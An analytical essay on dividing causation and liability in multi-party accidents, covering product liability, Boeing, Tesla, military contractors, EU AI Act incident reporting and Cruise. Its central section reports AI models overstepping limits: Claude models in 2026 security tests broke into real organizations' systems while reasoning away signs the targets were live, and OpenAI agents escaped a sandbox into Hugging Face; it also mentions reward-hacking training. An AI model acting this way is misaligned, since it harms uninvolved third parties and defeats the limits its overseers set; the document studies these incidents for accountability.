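The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant has shown that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical complexity. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

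This could matter a great deal to the patient in the hospital case, who has no way to examine the model. The patient must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so companies overstate the effect when they complain that the presumption comes close to reversing the burden of proof. But "likely" is close to the ordinary civil standard, so how much the presumption helps will depend on how little evidence judges accept. Companies also keep a strong defence in most countries, because they can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of learned systems will surely try to use this defence.

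Under the directive, a company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, although a court may reduce the award for the injured person's own fault. Tesla would therefore have owed all $129 million and would then have had to pursue McGee for his share. European claimants are worse off in other ways, because the directive provides no punitive damages and European courts usually award far less for grief and pain.

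The directive does not make deployers liable as such. A patient who blames the hospital's roster has to sue under national negligence or contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Boeing's criminal and civil cases

The two 737 MAX crashes involved faults at Boeing, the FAA, a repair shop and two airlines, which would have made them an ideal test of apportioning liability. The main American cases led to large payments but did not divide liability among these parties.

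In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States for misleading the FAA officials who decided what training MAX pilots needed. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with a settlement of about $2.5 billion. About 70 per cent of that went to airlines, $500 million to the families of the dead, and $243.6 million to the government as a fine.

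The charge concerned deception rather than the deaths, but the families argued that they were still entitled to the rights of crime victims. Judge Reed O'Connor therefore had to decide whether the conspiracy had caused the crashes. In October 2022 he applied a but-for test and found that it had. He reasoned that if Boeing had been honest, the FAA would have required better training and the pilots would have known how to respond to MCAS. This reasoning depends on several suppositions, and the last is weaker for the Ethiopian crew, who lost control even though they had received Boeing's bulletin.

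The prosecution then ended without a conviction. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department chose not to prosecute in return for commitments worth about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, though he made clear that he disagreed with the department's decision. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, and a Texas jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing paid and no individual was convicted, unlike in Tempe, where the operator got a criminal record and the company was not charged.

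In the civil cases over Ethiopian 302, Boeing accepted liability in November 2021 for the families' compensatory damages, and the families gave up punitive damages. Boeing could then no longer blame the pilots, but it probably thought a public trial of its own conduct would be worse. Juries therefore decide only how much each family should receive. The first jury to reach a verdict, in Chicago in November 2025, awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

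### Why few suits over military systems succeed

People harmed by military systems often cannot sue the government at all. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, from policy judgements and from injuries in foreign countries. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court also barred suits by service members for injuries connected with their service. The aircrew whom the USS Gettysburg shot down are therefore very unlikely to win damages from the Navy, whatever its investigators found.

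The alternative is to sue the contractor. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who had drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the military's contract required. The Supreme Court protected manufacturers from state-law design claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The IFF software in Aegis might not meet the second condition if it did something that the Navy's specifications did not allow.

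Some lower courts went further and blocked almost any claim connected with combat. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people. A federal appeals court dismissed the relatives' claims against the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of that protection by six votes to three. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, who worked for a subcontractor of the logistics company Fluor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army had cleared Nayeb to work there despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. Fluor was supposed to escort him around the base, but he walked about unsupervised for nearly an hour. He built the bomb with tools that he had checked out but did not need for his job.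 After investigating, the Army called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision "the primary contributing factor". Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor.

The majority held that federal law did not block the suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct that Hencely complained of. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes this as a change from a categorical rule to an inquiry into the contractor's specific conduct. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would try to blame the military for letting Nayeb in, and that a jury might judge wartime decisions.

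Alito's concern is realistic, and it also affects who pays. As with the bankrupt viewing company, the injured person cannot collect an immune party's share. If state law lets jurors assign part of the fault to the Army and makes Fluor liable only for its own part, Hencely bears the rest of the loss.

The same reasoning would make a suit over the school in Minab difficult. If Maven worked as the military had specified and officers relied on it too much, its makers would have a strong defence and the government would be immune. If a contractor had broken its instructions, for instance by ignoring a required check on the age of the data, *Hencely* would help the families' case. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defence contractors will reconsider their approach to risk and their prices, so the military may pay for some of this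 liability through its contracts.

### What the percentages measure

Jurors do not explain their percentages, so nobody can be certain why the *Benavides* jury divided responsibility 67 to 33. The split could reflect how much of the harm each party caused, how badly each behaved or how easily each could pay.

The case for dividing liability by causation is strongest when the harm comes in measurable amounts. In Halpern's example of the polluted river, company A dumped 100 of the 160 kilograms, so it should pay 62.5 per cent if every kilogram did the same damage. This is fair because each company pays for the damage it did, and engineers can check the figure. In most accidents with interacting faults, however, there are no separate amounts of harm to measure. If the crash needed both McGee's inattention and Autopilot's design, each was necessary for the whole crash, and the Shapley shares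 depend on how an analyst lists the faults.

Dividing liability by culpability fits what courts tell jurors to do. Under the American Law Institute's third *Restatement*, jurors consider the nature of each party's conduct, including the party's awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. English judges similarly weigh blameworthiness and "causative potency". The best argument for this approach is that it treats a driver who ignores the road differently from one who blinks at the wrong moment, even if both were but-for causes of a crash. But a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having behaved badly, and jurors then have to compare a driver's carelessness with a defect in a car.

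Culpability is probably the best explanation of the split in *Benavides*. Percentages of blame are relative, so a company that recklessly ignored a danger may deserve only a third of the blame if the driver was even more reckless. The jury's finding that the driver was primarily responsible therefore doesn't by itself remove the legal basis for punishing Tesla, contrary to the argument in the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). Whether Tesla was reckless at all is a separate question, and the better ground for its appeal.

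A party's ability to pay is not supposed to affect its percentage of fault. Justice Roger Traynor of California made the classic argument for considering it in 1944, in a suit over an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that an injury can overwhelm one person, whereas a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers. That is a good reason for strict liability or joint and several liability, but not for telling a jury that a rich company was more at fault than it was. A false percentage would also mislead designers who try to learn from the verdict.

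The jurors in *Benavides* do not seem to have made that mistake, since they put two-thirds of the responsibility on a private driver and one-third on Tesla, one of the world's most valuable companies. Tesla's wealth may instead have affected the $200 million punitive award. According to Tesla's motion, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury in closing that the company was worth about $77 billion, or $33.7 million for every day since the crash. The award was about six times that daily figure.

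## Attribution inside AI testing: the 2026 evaluation incidents

No court has divided responsibility for the security-testing incidents that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in 2026. The fullest attribution so far comes from Anthropic, which published three accounts between July and September. Its explanation changed a good deal between the first and the last.

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, so that they know what safeguards it needs. In a typical exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic used some exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. During these, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the live systems of real organizations, because an environment that both companies believed was sealed was connected to the internet.

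Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found six runs that had affected three organizations, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

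Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. As with Patriot's errors, the rate depends on which runs are counted. The July post does not give the number of runs that had a live connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among those runs was far higher.

The count was also too low because the AI agent Anthropic had used to search for relevant transcripts missed some. In August, staff gathering material for outside investigators found the missing transcripts, which included a fourth case from January. Anthropic disclosed that case, which brought the total to seven runs, in its September alignment assessment. By then it had screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

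### What each party got wrong

Anthropic's accounts mention faults by almost everyone involved, including the models.

| Party | Reported faults |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Told the models that they had no internet access; set no limits on where they could search; ran them without the safeguards on its released products |
| **Irregular** | Built the environments that had the open connection; gave one fictional target the same name as a real website |
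| **Both companies** | Misunderstood each other about internet access; did not check every connection beforehand; did not monitor the runs closely enough |
| **The models** | Explained away signs that systems were real, or assumed that real systems were part of the exercise |
| **The affected organizations** | Had weaknesses that the models could exploit with basic methods |

The open connection passes the but-for test. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as planned.

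It is less clear whose fault the connection was. In July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". Both descriptions can be true, but the second makes the connection sound much more like Irregular's mistake. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and everything in the table about its part comes from Anthropic, its customer.

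Anthropic also says in the August post that its internal security "was not a contributing factor". This is narrowly correct, because no model had to break through Anthropic's own defences. But Anthropic concedes in the same post that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, and that its company-wide security effort that spring had missed third-party evaluations. Under ICAO's definition, the lack of live monitoring was a contributing factor regardless of whose network the tests ran on.

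Better security at the affected organizations might also have stopped the models, and their weaknesses were probably but-for causes of the incidents. But these organizations had not agreed to take part in a test and owed the testers nothing, and Anthropic did not blame them. In July it promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it did not claim to be the only cause. It said in the same sentence that many factors contributed.

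One proposed remedy, stating in the prompt which systems were in scope, looks weaker in light of later evidence. The July post suggests that this would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. In September, Anthropic tested a reminder of the scope on Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the beginning might have kept the model inside the exercise at first but done little to stop it later.

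### From operational failure to misalignment

A model is misaligned if it tends to act in ways that its developer did not intend and would not want. Within about two months, Anthropic changed its view of how much misalignment contributed to the incidents.

| Account | Wording | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **30 July** | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | The test setup misled the models |
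| **31 August** | "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues" | The setup and the models' conduct |
| **September** | "most concerned by the misalignment present in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5" | The models' conduct, which the setup gave an opening |

(The "harness" is the software that runs a model during a test.)

The July explanation was that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The main evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Even in July, Anthropic criticized Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model had written that the step it was considering would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and went to great lengths to carry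 out the step.

In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now attributed the conduct to recklessness in pursuing its task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

The change rests partly on experiments that air accident investigators could not run on a pilot. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output that the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognize the evidence when shown each piece separately, but rarely did so while working on the task.

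Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen moments, with the evidence altered.

| Change to what Mythos 5 saw | Result |
|---|---|
| **Stronger signs that the internet was real** | At the moment of commitment, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11, but went ahead about as often as before |
| **A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet** | It never went ahead by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |

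This is in effect a but-for test of the July explanation. If the false belief had caused the conduct, weakening the belief should have changed the conduct, and for the most part it did not. The second row is more favourable to the model, because a model that always stops when told outright is not simply indifferent to harm. But it seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop, which is a very poor standard for deciding whether to break into a computer system.

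The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. Each rerun started partway through, so the model was continuing behavior already in the transcript. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the replies from the outside world, and AI graders classified most of the results. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it doubted its own claims about a simulation.

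The new assessment also overturned July's comparison of the models. In July, Claude Opus 4.7 looked worst because it was the only model that kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real. An unreleased research model looked best because it stopped by itself, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The July comparison rested on six runs, four by Opus 4.7 and one by each of the other two models. Because a model may act differently each time, those runs could show very little about how the models compare. The July post included this caveat.

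*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful act does not by itself prove misalignment, and that researchers who investigate alarming behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. In this case the innocent explanation came first, and closer study weakened it. The revision deserves some extra weight because it was unwelcome to Anthropic, while the reassuring parts of the assessment deserve less. For example, Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of the test its newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. It also reports that the newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in that test.

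Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, although by Anthropic's account the environment already had an open connection to the outside. The phrase fits the OpenAI case better. According to Anthropic, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

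An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributed the access to a "malfunction" of the models caused by misconfigured tests. This merges two faults that need separate repairs. The connection has to be closed, and the model has to be retrained to change how it treats evidence.

### METR's investigation

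Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the models involved. That would be especially useful because METR could repeat the reruns itself instead of relying on Anthropic's results. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

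METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Anthropic incidents by late November. Its updates page listed none, although eight weeks from September would have passed by then. The fourth incident came to light only because Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR's investigation.

Anthropic's introduction to the assessment covers METR's access but not who controls what METR may publish. Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show why that control matters. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help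 other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the redactions. Unlike the NTSB, METR has only the rights it can negotiate with the company it is investigating.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission can demand documents instead of negotiating for them. Its AI Office, which gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, has sent formal requests for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found these insufficient. The Commission's questions cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

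No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the office had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the models reached any organization in the EU. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

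The main legal obstacle is the act's research exemption. Lawyers argue that it covers these tests because the models were still under evaluation. Bloomberg's sources counter that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but is much harder to defend once a test has reached a third party's live systems. That argument concerns what the law should cover, however, and the Commission has to apply the law as written.

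The act requires the developer of a powerful model to assess and reduce the model's risks, so the Commission does not need to decide whether the model's conduct was a cause in its own right. An accident investigator does need to decide that, and a court might too if it had to divide a loss between Anthropic and Irregular.

### A separate cause or the developer's fault?

One view is that when a model carries on despite signs that it is acting on real systems, its conduct is a separate cause of the harm. The open connection made the harm possible, but the model would have done little or no damage if it had stopped at the first good evidence, so its conduct also passes the but-for test. The September reruns support this view, because Mythos 5 often went ahead even when the setup was no longer misleading.

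In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case. A hidden connection therefore cannot fully explain this kind of conduct.

A separate entry is also useful in practice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a framework that sorts the causes of such incidents into system-related factors (such as training), contextual factors (such as the instructions), and cognitive factors (such as a misunderstanding by the agent). An inquiry that recorded only the contextual factors would recommend a better-sealed test environment, but the model would still behave the same way in its next task, which might need an internet connection. Anthropic accepts this: "Ultimately,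 Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

The opposing view is that any fault in a model's conduct is the developer's. Anthropic trained the model, wrote the prompt, removed the safeguards and chose the partner. A model owns nothing, owes no legal duties and cannot be punished, so blaming it could make it what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame that belongs to its developer.

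The conduct was also foreseeable, at least in outline. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 study of internal AI agents at four companies, including Anthropic, described 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A company that tests a model's ability to attack computers can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable, so a court would be unlikely to treat the model's conduct as a superseding cause.

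Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which rewarded models for cheating or could not be solved honestly, contributed to the incidents. In a spring review, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the training environments in use for various problems, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. When researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that invited cheating, it attacked outside systems in simulations. This is good evidence that bad training can produce such conduct, but weaker evidence that it contributed to these incidents. In September, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the rate of such reasoning had not risen during training.

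The design of the tests also mattered. The environment automatically shut down the research model's intended target machine after 24 hours, and the model had no approved way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the run and allowed the model to end a broken task, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that the machine was gone. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had also tried and failed to abort. For these two models, the lack of a way to quit may explain more of what happened than any flaw in their reasoning.

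Separating causation from responsibility, as Wright recommends, resolves most of this dispute. If a human security tester had ignored the same evidence, an inquiry would record the tester's carelessness as a separate fault, and the employer would normally still be liable for it. An inquiry can likewise list a model's conduct as a contributing factor and name the developer as the party responsible for it. It does not have to settle what the model "knew", because the developer's fault depends on what the developer knew and did about the model's tendencies.

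A court should not assign the model a percentage of fault, because under several liability the injured organization would bear that share.

Whether an inquiry lists the model's conduct as a fault would matter most for dividing blame between Anthropic and Irregular. If the open connection were the only fault listed, and Irregular were to blame for it, Irregular would carry the whole Shapley share. Adding the model's conduct as a second necessary fault would move half of that share to Anthropic, even before counting the prompt or the missing monitoring. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational, the explanation under which Irregular's share would be largest. The September assessment is harder on Anthropic's own model and is also fairer to Irregular.

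## Reporting an AI incident with several causes

Anthropic decided for itself how to describe the causes of its test incidents, and revised its description within two months. Incident-reporting rules limit that freedom by setting who must report, how soon, and what the report must contain. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. Most of these rules require one report from one company, which suits an accident with one cause. If another company's equipment was partly at fault, that company often has no duty to report.

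### Article 73 of the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. The provider, which markets the system after developing it or having it developed, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

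Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident within 15 days after it or the deployer, the organization using the system, becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can file an incomplete report and complete it later. The NTSB took 20 months to state the cause of the Tempe crash, so a provider's first report can only be a provisional judgement.

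The provider must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives software updates, changed log files and overwritten training data as examples.

This rule protects evidence less well than it appears to. The provider has to give notice but does not need permission, and the ban does not cover routine updates made before anyone notices the harm. In the hypothetical hospital case, the developer could have replaced the model several times before anyone found the tumour, without breaking the rule. Requiring developers to keep a copy of every released version would protect evidence better and let them repair the live system at once.

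### The draft's test for causes

The Commission published the draft guidance on 26 September 2025, nearly two months after the act's deadline for issuing it. Under the draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This is the but-for test, with roughly the standard of proof used in civil courts.

The phrase "in its concrete form" repairs the test in a way that Fumerton and Kress rejected because it counts too many things as causes. If the patient would have died of the tumour anyway, but a year later, the model's miss would still count as a cause of the death. That matters less here than in a criminal court, because the only consequence is that a company has to file a report.

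Indirect causes also count. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the hospital case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor therefore overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

The next paragraph of the draft narrows this. The system must have been used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident must not be due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The hospital model's developer could try to rely on the second condition, arguing that its instructions tell doctors to examine every scan themselves, so the doctor's hasty sign-off caused the harm and no report is due.

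The argument should fail, because automation complacency makes such an error predictable. But the draft is unclear about incidents caused by both a malfunction and a user's error. If any user error that passes the but-for test were enough to exclude an incident, most incidents with interacting faults would go unreported, including the draft's example of the overlooked condition. A more sensible reading would exclude an incident only if the provider could not have foreseen the user's error.

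| Variation on the hospital case | Could the developer foresee the user's error? | Reportable on the sensible reading? |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor accepts "no finding" because the confidence figure is behind a menu** | Yes | Yes |
| **The doctor sees the 54 per cent and signs off anyway to clear the queue** | Probably | Probably |
| **The doctor uses a model sold for adult scans on a child** | Only if such use is common or easy to predict | Uncertain |
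| **The doctor loads another patient's scan, which the model reads correctly** | It makes no difference, because the model did not malfunction | No |

Even with clearer wording, the provider would be the first to apply the test, within days and with a stake in the result. In Tempe, Uber might have called its operator's watching a television show an unexpected error, although it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Without a report, a regulator would have had little reason to ask for those disciplinary records. A safer rule would require a report whenever the system malfunctioned and let the provider argue there that the user was mainly at fault.

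EU medical-device law handles this better. Its definition of an incident, which the draft cites in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", and the menu that hid the confidence figure is such a feature. That law would probably govern the hospital case anyway. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only about infringements of fundamental rights, for example if the model missed far more tumours in one ethnic group. A report of a single missed tumour would go to the medical-device authorities. The draft's two medical examples therefore illustrate a duty that will rarely apply to medical software.

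The viewing software contains no AI, so its maker would have no duty under Article 73 in any case. Where the article does apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer. But nobody has to tell the maker of a partner system about the incident, even when that maker has the only record of what the user saw.

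### No final guidance and a later start

The guidance appears not to have been finalized as of early December 2026. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final text to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the document as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which already reflects a law passed in July 2026.

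That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. But the regulation did not change the date for Article 73, which was 2 August 2026, and readers disagree about whether the reporting duty was postponed too. Latvijas Banka treats it as postponed, while Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as already in force for AI in some regulated products.

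Latvijas Banka's reading is more convincing because the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed, and until it applies, Article 73 covers no systems. Even then, a system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment model from 2027 for years without the duty applying.

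### What other schemes ask about cause

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The duty already applies, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it. The code requires more detail about causes than any other scheme compared here. A developer that signs it agrees to report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

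Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code also makes signatories consider near misses, which the act never mentions. OpenAI had reported to the Commission that its AI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, which does not obviously meet the act's definition of a serious incident. Hennis attributes the decision to report partly to a line in the code stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission takes the same position in the reporting template for these models. That assurance may have encouraged OpenAI to report, but the company was also under heavy public pressure to disclose more. The Commission has not revealed when the report arrived or which provision OpenAI filed it under.

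It is also unsettled how far the act applies to a developer's own tests. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the act. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts are discussing whether to extend the act to technology still in testing. The Commission's follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on how many incidents happened, whether they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The answers would reveal little about how a developer and an outside testing company shared the fault.

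American state laws require much less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might need a full investigation to find out whether all these conditions are met, and so whether it has to report. The report needs to include little more than the date and a brief summary. SB 53 allows 15 days for reporting, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

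Arnold and Llerena doubt that these laws covered the Hugging Face incident. The incident also shows why reports need to be linked. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was running on its models. Until then, people reading about the attack had only Hugging Face's account and didn't know which developer to question.

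Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from carmakers and operators whose automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of a crash. Since a 2025 amendment, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes. The form has fields for speeds, road conditions and a narrative, but no separate field for cause.

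Two other schemes do not require anyone to report incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can compare their records. Its definition of an incident includes harm from "one or more AI systems", so it can cover interacting faults. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and most are press articles. Its third entry concerns MCAS and its fourth concerns the Tempe crash. For some entries, analysts have recorded technical causes and marked each as known or potential. Adding that distinction would improve every other form discussed here, although analysts working from press articles will seldom know much about how a system works internally.

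| Scheme | Who reports | What it asks about cause | Are several reports on one event linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 73** | The provider, after an alert from the deployer if the deployer noticed first | Whether a causal link is at least reasonably likely | Not required |
| **EU code of practice** | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Chain of events and root-cause analysis | Not required |
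| **SB 53** | Developers of frontier models; the public may also report | Nothing specific | Not required |
| **RAISE Act** | Developers of frontier models | Nothing specific | Not required |
| **NHTSA's order** | Carmakers and operators | Nothing specific | Yes, through a shared identifier in the published data |
| **OECD framework** | Whoever a country or database chooses | How the AI system is connected to the harm | Depends on who adopts it |
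| **AI Incident Database** | Anyone | Known and potential technical causes, for some entries | Yes, under one incident number |

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead about the cause. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she was seriously injured.

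Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described both collisions but left out the dragging, the one part in which no other driver was involved and the car's software made things worse. A reader would reasonably have concluded that a human driver caused the crash and that the driverless car just happened to be in the way.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before or during Cruise's meetings with officials the next day. Staff tried to play the full video at those meetings and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections sometimes interrupted it, and nobody explained what it showed. The review found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting media reports that their car, rather than the other driver, had caused the accident. Being right about the first collision seems to have distracted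 them from the second fault.

The but-for test gives a clear result if an inquiry applies it to each injury separately. The human driver's collision was a but-for cause of everything that followed, including the dragging, while the software's mistake was a but-for cause only of the injuries from the dragging. A form with a question about what caused "the crash" makes it easy for a company to report only the first cause. The form should instead include a timeline that continues until the vehicle and everyone it hit have come to rest, with every action the automated system took after the first contact.

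California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The admission probably deserves more weight than that finding because it went against Cruise's interests, though companies also make admissions to avoid a trial.

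### A record for the hospital case

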